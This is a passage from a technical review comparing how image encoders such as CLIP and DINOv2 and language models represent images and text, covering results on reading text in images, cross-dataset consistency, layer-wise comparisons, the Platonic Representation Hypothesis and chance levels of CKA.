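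| Parameters | All questions: image-only | All questions: CLIP | Text and charts: image-only | Text and charts: CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

At 1 billion parameters, CLIP is far ahead on text, much as Liu and colleagues found. The image-only encoders improve steadily with size, while CLIP hardly changes. At 7 billion parameters, the image-only encoder scores higher than CLIP on average, helped by a lead of 61.5 to 55.4 on questions about visual detail and spatial layout, though CLIP still does better on text. When Fan and colleagues showed the largest image-only encoder 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, its score on text and charts rose to 39.4.

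As longer training raised the number of images from 2 to 8 billion, the same encoder became better at reading but worse at tasks that rely on individual patches. Its score for segmenting scenes fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its error in estimating depth grew from 0.380 to 0.491. DINOv3's Gram anchoring loss is meant to prevent this kind of decline.

Besides increasing model size, training on images that contain text improved reading. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to select these images, then trained 2-billion-parameter encoders on them.

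| Training images | Method | Text and charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Image-only | 26.8 |
| The 50.3% with readable text | Image-only | 33.2 |
| The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | Image-only | 40.4 |
| All | CLIP | 36.1 |

Every encoder processed 2 billion images in total, so the one trained on 1.3 percent of the collection went through its 26 million images about 77 times. It beat CLIP on text and charts without any captions, though it lost 2.1 points on general questions.

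This shows that an encoder can learn to read text in images without captions. Captions may still help, because Fan and colleagues didn't train a CLIP model on the filtered images for comparison. In both studies, CLIP read text better than the caption-free encoder when both were trained on the same images, at least when the number of images was also equal.

### From a written word to the thing it names

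An encoder may distinguish the printed words "horse" and "house" without connecting either word to an animal or a building. Karki and colleagues tested for this connection using images of object names in various fonts and sizes. They trained a classifier on an encoder's vectors for photographs of 143 kinds of object and tested it on the images of their names, then did the reverse. The classifier should still work if the encoder gives similar vectors to a photograph of a horse and an image of the word "horse".

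One study tested three encoders of about 1 billion parameters, all trained on MetaCLIP images: a CLIP model, Fan and colleagues' image-only DINOv2-style model, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in the pixels of hidden patches. In CLIP, the ability to recognise photographs rose steeply about 40 percent of the way through the layers, and recognition of printed words followed at about 60 percent. The connection between the two appeared only in the last tenth of the network.

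The two image-only encoders recognised both photographs and words well by about two thirds of the way through their layers, but the classifier stayed close to chance when it had to transfer from one to the other. They also failed a test with 90 pairs of similarly spelled words. In CLIP's last layers, a photograph of a horse was closer to the word "horse" than to "house", while the other encoders showed no such difference.

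So the two encoders process images similarly through much of their depth and differ most in the final layers, where CLIP's loss acts directly. This fits the finding that contrastive training affects an encoder's last few layers most. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 only in the middle layers would therefore miss the main effect of training on captions.

The connection between written words and photographs doesn't strictly require captions. Karki and colleagues found some transfer between the two in the 7-billion-parameter image-only encoder, which was also trained on more images. Increasing the encoder's size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters had mainly improved how it represented letters and word length. An encoder trained without captions could learn the connection from pictures that contain both the word and the thing, such as a labelled poster, because DINOv2's loss pulls together the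 representations of different crops of the same image. Karki and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Whether a similarity holds on other images

Similarity scores depend on the images used, so a result for CLIP and DINOv2 on one kind of image may not hold for others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examines this with 64 vision models, including four sizes of DINOv2 and several versions of CLIP, on 23 datasets that range from pets to satellite images and tissue samples.

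For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then took two datasets, $A$ and $B$, and correlated the two lists of scores:

$$r_{AB}=\text{corr}\big(\text{CKA}_A(f,g),\ \text{CKA}_B(f,g)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ run over all pairs of models. If $r_{AB}$ is close to 1, pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if all the scores are lower there. The average over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. One dataset is therefore a fair guide to the next, but not a reliable one. Close-up pictures of aircraft and medical images agreed least with the rest.

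How consistent the similarity scores were across datasets depended mainly on the models' training objectives. Scores between self-supervised models (those that learn from images without labels or captions, like DINOv2) were the most consistent. Image-text models like CLIP had the highest similarity to one another. Scores between image-text models and classifiers trained on labelled images were the least consistent. The researchers suggest that captions and labels tie an encoder to particular categories that matter on some datasets but not others.

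The choice of models makes it hard to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data. All the models trained on billions of images were image-text models. None of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet, while 16 of the 20 self-supervised models were trained only on ImageNet. Image-text models may resemble one another partly because they were trained on similar web pages.

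To control for architecture and size, the researchers picked six models: a convolutional network and a Large vision transformer for each of the three training objectives. DINOv2 was one of them. Each model's similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets. This was true even of the two CLIP models, whose similarities to other image-text models were less consistent. Architecture and size are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the six models still differ in their training data.

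The researchers also compared each pair of models' CKA with their difference in accuracy. On datasets with a single kind of object, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs were both accurate and dissimilar. Its photographs cover a thousand varied categories and contain backgrounds and other clues, so models can classify them accurately in different ways. The nearly equal ImageNet scores of 65.8 and 66.4 percent are therefore poor evidence that the controlled CLIP and DINO encoders represent images alike.

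### Pathology models with the same training method

If the training objective largely determined how encoders represent images, encoders trained with the same objective should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested this on encoders for microscope images of tissue. Three (UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath) were trained with DINOv2's method, and three (CONCH, PLIP and KEEP) learned from images with captions. None had trained on the 50,000 test images, which came from slides of four types of cancer.

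The highest RSA score was 0.555, between UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, which were both trained with DINOv2's method. But UNI2 was also the model least similar to Virchow2, which was trained with the same method. The model closest to both CONCH and KEEP was Prov-GigaPath, which was trained without captions. Each of the three image-only encoders was trained on slides from a different hospital network, so differences in data may have outweighed the shared objective. Mishra and Lotter do not identify the cause, and they mention training settings as another possibility.

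All six encoders grouped patches by slide much more strongly than by cancer type. Part of the grouping by slide came from differences in how the slides were dyed. Correcting for these differences weakened it by between 5.5 percent (CONCH) and 20.5 percent (PLIP), but barely changed which encoders resembled each other.

The encoders did differ by training objective in one way. The image-text encoders, especially CONCH, concentrated their variance in relatively few directions, while the image-only encoders, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, spread theirs more widely. This agrees with the prediction from the losses that DINOv2's vectors should cover more directions than CLIP's. Mishra and Lotter suggest that matching images to captions compresses the image vectors because captions leave out so much. However, the image-only encoders were also larger and had more training data, so this comparison can't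 show that the objective caused the difference.

### Objective, data and architecture

The effects of objective and data on reading text in images are fairly clear. With the same training images, captions gave CLIP an advantage of several points. Changing only the training images raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter image-only encoder by 13.6 points, more than the 9.3 points that separated it from CLIP. The exact form of the contrastive objective mattered little. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP with SigLIP's loss, its average score on image questions went from 41.4 to 40.8, and with a frozen Vicuna-7B as its text encoder it scored 40.5.

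The evidence on overall similarity is less consistent. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports that architecture is the main predictor of similarity. In its comparison, CLIP and DINOv2 fall in one cluster of transformers, while convolutional networks form a looser cluster. The 64-model study instead found that models grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture.

The images may explain part of this disagreement. *The Triangle of Similarity* shows this result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object in pictures only 32 pixels wide. With so little to distinguish, how an architecture handles blurry input could matter more than what the model learned about objects. The larger study also covers more combinations of architecture and objective, which makes its result more convincing for ordinary photographs, though it doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.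 Either way, architecture can't explain much of the difference between CLIP and DINOv2, because both usually use a vision transformer.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of a representation models have in common. They computed a similarity matrix $S$ for each of 162 vision models from 22,248 photographs of objects, and approximated it as

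$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\geq 0$$

where $W$ has one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for food, for example, and another for anything red. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured how well each dimension recurred across all the models.

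They then showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights for 1,059 of these dimensions. People found no common theme in 78 percent of the dimensions that recurred least, but in only 4 percent of those that recurred most. Of the latter, 80 percent showed a shared kind of object or concept, sometimes along with a shared appearance. So models agree mostly on categories. The dimensions that set a model apart often have no theme that people can name, yet they contributed about as much to the model's similarity matrix as the common ones.

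The contrast between meaning in CLIP and appearance in DINO is less neat than this suggests. It describes the image pairs that Liu and colleagues selected, but much of the difference between two encoders may have no such description.

Mahner and colleagues also found that none of objective, data, architecture or size explained how common a model's dimensions were among other models. This is compatible with the 64-model study because the two measure different things. A CLIP model and a DINOv2 model can each share half of their dimensions with most other models and still resemble models trained with their own objective more than they resemble each other.

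### What happens between the first layer and the last

Encoders with similar final vectors may compute them in different ways. Mahaut and Baroni compared four large models layer by layer, though CLIP wasn't one of them. The models were DINOv2, two image classifiers (a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, which is a modern convolutional network), and iGPT, OpenAI's GPT-style model for images. iGPT reads an image as a sequence of pixels and learns to predict the next one.

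Information imbalance measures how well one representation space predicts which images are neighbours in another, with lower values meaning better prediction. On 10,000 images, layers at similar depths usually matched best, but DINOv2's last layers did not follow this pattern.

| From | To | Information imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late DINOv2 layer | Classifying vision transformer | 0.4 or lower |
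| Classifying vision transformer | Late DINOv2 layers | About 0.6 |
| Late DINOv2 layer | iGPT | 0.6 or lower |
| Early iGPT layer | DINOv2's layer 35 | 0.92 |
| Late DINOv2 layer | ConvNeXt | About 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt | Late DINOv2 layers | About 0.5 |
| Any iGPT layer | Any other iGPT layer | 0.15 or lower |

After layer 33 of 40, DINOv2's neighbours became hard to predict from any other model, with values consistently above 0.4. To find out what these layers contain, Mahaut and Baroni sorted images by three simple properties: edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each property, they formed groups of 100 images with high, middle and low values, then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it. Random neighbours would share a group 15.2 percent of the time.

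In early layers, the share was above 48 percent in every model. It fell substantially in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In a separate test on photographs that several people had named, neighbouring images shared more names in deeper layers of every model except iGPT. By the final layers, DINOv2's neighbours were alike in both appearance and meaning, while the classifiers' neighbours were alike mostly in meaning. For a photograph of a dog on grass, DINOv2's neighbours in the late layers were dogs on similar grass, while ConvNeXt's included dogs on logs and wooden floors.

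Mahaut and Baroni attribute this asymmetry to the training objectives. A classifier can discard colour and texture once it has identified the category, whereas DINOv2's loss rewards distinctions within a category. They add that DINOv2 has the widest layers of the four models, which leaves more room for detail. Retained detail is a good explanation for the asymmetry with the vision transformer. It is a weaker explanation for ConvNeXt, which also discards low-level information but has the same imbalance in both directions. ConvNeXt probably makes some distinctions that DINOv2 doesn't.

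The evidence is mixed on whether CLIP belongs with the classifiers. Training on captions also rewards learning categories, and the pairs chosen by Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP resembles the classifiers. But in Kitessa and Zhao's regression test, CLIP's final vectors did about as well as DINOv2's class token. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that CLIP did significantly better than DINOv2 on a test of sensitivity to the overall structure of an image, though both models lost a little of this sensitivity in their last layers. CLIP may therefore keep a good deal of visual information, but with less influence on which images are neighbours.

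*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the same general order of processing in CLIP and DINOv2, from colours and lines to objects.

Architecture affects how smooth this progression is. The information imbalance fluctuated from one ConvNeXt layer to the next, with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, compared with less than 0.05 in the three transformers. A linear classifier for a single category could be perfect at one ConvNeXt layer, fail at the next few and recover later. ConvNeXt models trained with DINOv3's method changed more smoothly, though not as smoothly as transformers, so the training method or the larger amount of data also plays a part.

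iGPT is the exception to the usual order. All its layers arrange images in much the same way, and the arrangement most resembles the early layers of the other models. Its neighbours had the most meaning in common in the middle layers, where the dog's neighbours were mostly four-legged animals, but even there the effect was weak. In the late layers it had largely disappeared. Linear classifiers trained on three other image collections showed the same rise and fall, while in the other models accuracy kept improving with depth.

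Training to predict the next pixel is a plausible cause of the decline in the last layers. Knowing that a picture shows a dog helps a little with that prediction, but the colour of the neighbouring pixels helps much more, so the last layers return to local detail. Language models also tend to have their most useful layers before the end, but their decline is usually much milder, probably because the next word depends more on what a text is about than the next pixel depends on what a picture shows.

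## How far image encoders and language models agree

DINOv2 and text-only language models are not directly trained to represent pictures and their captions similarly, so any agreement between the two kinds of model needs an explanation.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues propose that training pushes capable models towards one shared way of representing their data, and that this shared representation is a statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows cast by events in the world.

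Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards a shared representation. One is the number of tasks a model must solve, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. As evidence, they tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks and found that models that solved more tasks also agreed more with one another. However, the strong models may agree partly because they share an architecture and learned from real photographs. Seventeen of the models are vision transformers. The other 61 are convolutional networks, most of which were each trained on a different dataset, often a synthetic one.

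Size is another pressure. If a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to come close to it than two small ones. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which larger image classifiers resembled one another more than smaller ones did. The last pressure is neural networks' tendency to find simple fits to their data, which Huh and colleagues argue grows with size. They cite evidence for this tendency but don't test whether it makes models agree.

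For the second part of the argument, they analyse an idealised learner that receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time. At its optimum, the similarity of two vectors is

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a dog and a lead each appear in 1 percent of all moments, and both appear in 0.5 percent. Their pointwise mutual information is $\log(0.005/0.0001)=\log 50\approx 3.9$. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so a learner trained on either ends up with the same similarity matrix.

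A small case study with colours supports this. Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models. The layouts roughly matched each other and the way people perceive colour differences. However, none of the models in their main experiment is the idealised learner. DINOv2 learns by matching crops of the same photograph, and a GPT-style model learns by predicting the next token.

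Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that the hypothesis combines five claims: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first claim and reject the last. "Dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, although nobody has observed a dragon.

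Huh and colleagues allow a weaker reading, in which an "event" is whatever links a picture to a sentence. Dragons fit that reading, but the shared structure is then a model of what people depict and write about. Similarity scores are direct evidence only of whether models share a structure and whether they share more of it over time.

### Scores on Wikipedia images and captions

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They rated each language model by how many bits it needs to encode each byte of web text, since a model that predicts text better needs fewer.

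Language models' agreement with image encoders rose roughly in line with this rating, and better image encoders also agreed more with language models. CLIP's image encoder agreed with language models more than encoders trained without captions did. Fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet photographs into about 12,000 categories lowered the agreement. A likely reason is that a classifier needs to identify only the main object, while a caption may also mention the place or the action, so fine-tuning does not train the encoder to keep that information.

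The highest mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

Two later studies report scores to compare with this one: *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). Both used Wikipedia pairs and ten neighbours.

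| Pair of models | Score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | 0.143 | Herbst and colleagues |
| DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | Balestriero and LeCun |
| A large CLIP image encoder and the best language model tested with it | 0.210 | Balestriero and LeCun |
| DINOv2 and CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 | Balestriero and LeCun |
| Two vision models | 0.538 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | About 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |

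Two models of the same kind share only about half of their nearest neighbours, so the image-text score of 0.16 is better compared with 0.5 than with 1. Compared this way, the agreement between image encoders and language models looks considerably stronger, though it is still well below the agreement between two models of the same kind.

Herbst and colleagues also found that agreement was low in the early layers and peaked late, at layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, but never at the final layers. Kutlu, who used CKA and tested fewer depths, had found the highest agreement at the last layer of the language models. When Herbst and colleagues compressed each space with principal component analysis, about 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the agreement, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. The agreement collapsed with very few dimensions, so one or two dominant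 directions can't account for it.

Captions that describe the picture well give higher scores. On COCO and on DOCCI, a dataset with long and detailed captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with two text embedding models. CLIP's own image and text encoders agreed less with each other, even though CLIP learned from matched pairs. This can happen because CLIP's loss never compares one image with another, so it doesn't directly require similar images to have similar captions.

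CLIP's text encoder may be weaker than its image encoder. In the table, the text encoder agrees less with DINOv2 than Qwen2.5-72B does, while the image encoder has the highest image-text agreement score.

### Why next-token prediction is a slow route

Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors from all becoming the same. Suppose one JEPA trains on pairs of photographs of the same scene and another on pairs of descriptions of the same scene. If both kinds of pair link the same states of the world, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two models learn representations that differ at most by a rotation.

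The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that each observation fully determines the state behind it, which no caption does. The useful part is the account of what goes wrong when the pairs are less suitable. Two crops of one photograph share the viewpoint and the lighting as well as the scene. A model trained on them may use some of its dimensions for lighting, and no caption encoder has anything to match those dimensions with. If a model with $k$ dimensions spends $r$ of them this way, its squared distance from any encoder of captions, after the best rotation, is at least $2r$, where two unrelated encoders would be at $2k$. (The vectors have equal variance in every direction.)

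DINOv2 falls into this category because it learns from image crops. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token models do too, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author's style and word choice as well as a subject.

They tested this by training text models on text that accompanies web images. A JEPA that learned from two descriptions of the same image scored 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction on the same text needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. After 900 million samples, a JEPA with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184, which is higher than Qwen2.5-72B's score.

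The comparison on the same texts is good evidence that the training objective matters, and that next-token prediction produces this kind of agreement inefficiently. The comparison with Qwen is less fair because the JEPA was trained on pairs of texts known to belong to the same image. The JEPA never processed an image, but the pairing gave it information about images that an ordinary language model never receives.

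### What captions leave out

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and text don't carry the same information. Words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information an image and its caption share limits how closely image and language models can agree. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise very detailed captions to various lengths. The more detailed the captions, the better the image and language models agreed.

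Caption content also affects whether better language models agree more with image encoders. Other researchers had found that this trend no longer holds for newer models on Wikipedia captions (see the next section). Across 21 language models, Herbst and colleagues found that agreement with DINOv3 correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, at 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on DOCCI. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length can't be the main reason for the difference. Wikipedia captions often give a name or a date, while DOCCI captions describe what is visible.

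A language model's agreement with image encoders doesn't track all of its abilities. On DOCCI, agreement correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on school science questions, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Huh and colleagues had reported that models agreeing more with DINOv2 also did better on GSM8K. Their set of models included older and weaker ones, and across a wide enough range of quality, almost any two abilities correlate.

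In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. They also found that systems whose image encoder and language model agree better make fewer of the mistakes that vision-language models are known for. If they are right, the limit on alignment that Huh and colleagues thought "might or might not be practically important" does matter in practice.

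### Matching captions to images with a sentence encoder

Separately trained image and language models score highest when the language model is a sentence encoder. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.72 between DINOv2 and the sentence encoder All-Roberta-large-v1 on 5,000 COCO images and their captions. They then shuffled a growing share of the pairs to test whether the score depended on matching each image with its own caption.

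| Share of pairs shuffled | Measured CKA | $0.72\,(1-s)^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last column gives a simple prediction, where $s$ is the share of captions shuffled. Each comparison in CKA involves two items and is meaningful only if both still have the right caption. With 20 percent shuffled, that is true of $0.8\times0.8=64$ percent of comparisons. The measured values follow the prediction closely, so nearly all of the 0.72 comes from the correct pairing rather than the general shape of the two spaces.

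This agreement is strong enough to match captions to images. In the matching test described earlier, Maniparambil and colleagues shuffled the captions of 500 images and also used 320 pairs whose correct match was known. They could not try every order of the captions, so they used an approximate search for the order with the highest CKA. A random order would match 0.2 percent of the captions correctly.

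| Image encoder | COCO captions matched | NoCaps captions matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's image encoder | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| DINOv2 | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet labels | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| CLIP's image and text encoders together | 97.1% | 99.5% |

The first three rows use the sentence encoder. In the NoCaps column, the known pairs still came from COCO, while the 500 test images included objects that COCO doesn't cover. This change affected DINOv2's results less than ConvNeXt's.

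The method trains no network or map, but it depends on the 320 known pairs and how they are chosen. Picking them from different clusters of images, so that they covered many kinds of scene, raised accuracy from 57.3 to 65.5 percent. The sentence encoder can also be multilingual, and with one, CLIP's image encoder matched 30.9 percent of Korean captions, compared with 0.5 percent using CLIP's own text encoder.

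DINOv2's CKA was comparable to that of the CLIP models, although it was trained on fewer images and no captions. But among encoders trained only on ImageNet's main set of 1.3 million photographs, all those trained with category labels agreed with the sentence encoder more than those trained on images alone. Human categories seem to help most when training data is limited.

None of these results covers GPT-style models, which Maniparambil and colleagues left out because they produce no single vector for a whole sentence. All-Roberta-large-v1 learned by filling in hidden words and then by contrastive training on pairs of related sentences, which resembles the JEPA's training on two descriptions of one scene. Its CKA of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence of what next-token prediction achieves. In Kutlu's test on COCO, even a very small sentence encoder agreed with DINOv2 more than any of the 7-billion-parameter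 language models did.

### Averaging captions and choosing images

To find out how much extra captions help, He and colleagues averaged the vectors of several captions of the same COCO image and repeated their regressions between image and text vectors. Agreement rose with each added caption, up to all five human-written ones. They then added paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for up to 15 captions per image, and the gains stopped at around ten. Averaging over images that Stable Diffusion generated from the captions also helped, up to about seven images.

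With shuffled pairs, averaging brought no gain and the scores stayed near zero, so averaging doesn't raise the score of just any two sets of vectors. Averaged captions mainly helped when the regression predicted text from images, and averaged images mainly helped when it predicted images from text. In both cases, the regression was predicting the averaged vectors. Random variation in a target limits how well anything can predict it, so this pattern fits the idea that averaging removes noise. The point at which the gains stop may not mean much, since paraphrases add little information to the original captions.

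He and colleagues also altered the images and captions to find out what the agreement depends on. Rotating the images by 15 degrees didn't lower it. Removing colour made no difference with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, but lowered agreement slightly with three newer families, perhaps because their vectors reflect colour words better. Removing the background lowered agreement in all the models, and removing the objects lowered it further. Scrambling the word order of the captions lowered agreement more than deleting everything except the nouns, at least when predicting text from images. Word order carries meaning, but scrambled text is also unlike the training data, so some of the drop may occur because the models represent it poorly.

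The agreement is fine-grained enough to reflect people's preferences. When two generated pictures illustrated the same prompt, the one people preferred agreed better with the text in every pair of models tested.

The choice of images also affects agreement. Beyond the twofold difference described earlier, Hosseini and colleagues found that agreement with language models rose when they dropped the quarter of the images on which their four vision models disagreed most, and fell when they dropped the quarter with the least disagreement. Both effects held for every combination of the four vision models and 12 language models, measured with a version of CKA that counts only nearest neighbours.

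To check that the level of agreement depends on the images rather than the particular models, Hosseini and colleagues built a consensus from three of the vision models and measured how far the fourth model's vector for each image was from that consensus. Images that the three models disagreed on tended to be far from the consensus in the fourth as well, with correlations from 0.21 for DINOv2 to 0.43 for CLIP. So some images are harder for all the models to agree on, but much of the disagreement is specific to each model. The researchers haven't identified what the easy images have in common. A plausible guess is that these images show a single clear subject, which a caption would also name.

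### Whether language is the point of convergence

If image and language models are converging, each kind may be moving towards the other, or only one may be moving. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that models of all kinds converge on the structure of language. The title refers to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the limits of my language mean the limits of my world". Their evidence comes from 22 vision models, 29 language models and seven models of three-dimensional shapes.

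CKA and the mutual neighbour score give the same result in both directions, so Zhang and colleagues used cycle-kNN, which doesn't:

$$\text{cycle-kNN}(X\to Y)=\text{share of items } i \text{ with } i\in\bigcup_{j\in N_k^Y(i)}N_k^X(j)$$

The vision-to-language procedure starts with an item, finds its ten nearest captions, then collects the ten nearest images of each. The item counts as a success if its own image is among them. On the Wikipedia pairs, the average score was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 from language to vision. Zhang and colleagues take the difference, 0.010 when calculated before rounding, as a sign that vision moves towards language. The difference was positive on average for all 22 vision models, and for 83 percent of the individual pairs of models.

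There are two reasons to doubt this reading. The measure compares finished models, so it can't show that representations are moving toward language. And if language were the end point, one might expect the gap to change as models improve, but it was unrelated to model size across models from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters.

A gap can also arise without any convergence. In experiments with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues produced one just by making one set of points more compact than the other. They measure compactness by the average distance between unit vectors, which is small in any strongly anisotropic space. The compactness of language models may therefore have little to do with the structure of language. To prove that the measure is asymmetric, they use just two lists of six numbers, (15, 26, 49, 60, 87, 90) and (34, 56, 58, 57, 63, 37). With two neighbours, the scores are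 5/6 in one direction and 1/2 in the other, a gap more than 30 times as large as the one between vision and language.

Some of the results also conflict with each other or with other groups' findings. Zhang and colleagues prove that with one neighbour the two directions must give the same score, unless some distances are tied, yet they report a significant gap between them. Their mutual neighbour score between vision and language models is 0.385, while other groups found 0.14 to 0.21 on Wikipedia pairs. The smallest vision transformer scores higher than the largest DINOv3 (0.639 against 0.538), whereas Huh and colleagues found that better image encoders agree more with language models.

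The 29 language models tested agree more with one another than the vision models do, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857. But the language models all learned by predicting the next token, while the vision models had several different objectives, which could explain the difference. The evidence that language is the point of convergence is weak so far.

### Language models that also train on images

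When developers connect an image encoder to a trained language model, they usually continue training on pictures and text together. The model's ability to describe a picture does not establish whether this training changed how it arranges concepts.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) uses RSA to compare the distances between words in brain scans with those in ten models. The scans came from 16 people who thought about 180 words, such as "bird", while seeing each word in six sentences or with six pictures. Two of the models allow a fairly direct test, because LLaVA-NeXT started from Llama 3 and IDEFICS2 from Mistral.

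With sentences, neither LLaVA-NeXT nor IDEFICS2 matched the brain's language network or visual network significantly better than the language model it started from (Llama 3 and Mistral, respectively). With pictures, both did, but they had received the pictures, like the people in the scanner, while Llama 3 and Mistral had received only the word. When Bavaresco and colleagues withheld the pictures, IDEFICS2 still matched the brain better than Mistral did, but LLaVA-NeXT matched the visual network less well than Llama 3 did.

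Two older, smaller models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, did gain from images. They matched the brain better with sentences than the text-only BERT did, and still did when they received only the words from the picture condition. Both models combine text and image regions through attention and learned from the two together, so how a model learns from images may matter more than whether it does. All the correlations with sentences were low (0.10 or less), so small gains would be hard to detect.

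Bavaresco and colleagues also removed the part of each model's distances that its text-only counterpart could predict. For LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2, this significantly weakened the match with activity in the brain's visual network. Some of that match was therefore already present in Llama 3 and Mistral, which had learned from text alone.

Training on images can raise the agreement between pictures and captions when the objective includes matching the two. In Herbst and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model designed to produce comparable vectors for images and text, had the highest neighbour agreement, ahead of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and every pairing of separately trained models.

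Such models may also have a shared internal space. Zhang and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' Semantic Hub Hypothesis, which holds that a language model brings different languages and kinds of input into a common space organised around language. Wu and colleagues support it by changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its output, which is stronger evidence about how a model works than a similarity score. But a hub inside one model that has learned to handle several kinds of input doesn't show that separately trained models converge on language.

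## Testing the agreement for chance, scale and caption noise

A similarity score depends on more than the two models it compares. Wide models tend to get a higher CKA even if they have nothing in common, neighbour overlap falls as the set of images grows, and vague captions lower both scores. Researchers have corrected for each effect, and some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis no longer holds after the corrections.

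### CKA between unrelated models

The chance level of a score is its average value when images and captions are paired at random. Shuffling the captions measures this directly, because it breaks the pairing but leaves both representation spaces unchanged.

For CKA, the average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the centred similarity matrices of the images and the captions, and let $t_K$ and $t_L$ be the sums of their diagonal entries. A diagonal entry is an item's similarity to itself, so it stays on the diagonal however one orders the items. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal entry of $\tilde L$ becomes $t_L/n$. Centring makes the entries of the whole matrix add up to zero, so the entries off the diagonal add up to $-t_L$, and each of them averages $-t_L/(n(n-1))$. The same holds for the sums in $\tilde K$, so the average numerator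 of CKA is

$$\frac{t_Kt_L}{n}+\frac{t_Kt_L}{n(n-1)}=\frac{t_Kt_L}{n-1}$$

Dividing by the denominator of CKA, which doesn't change, gives

$$\text{average CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_K\,\text{PR}_L}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of how many dimensions a model uses.

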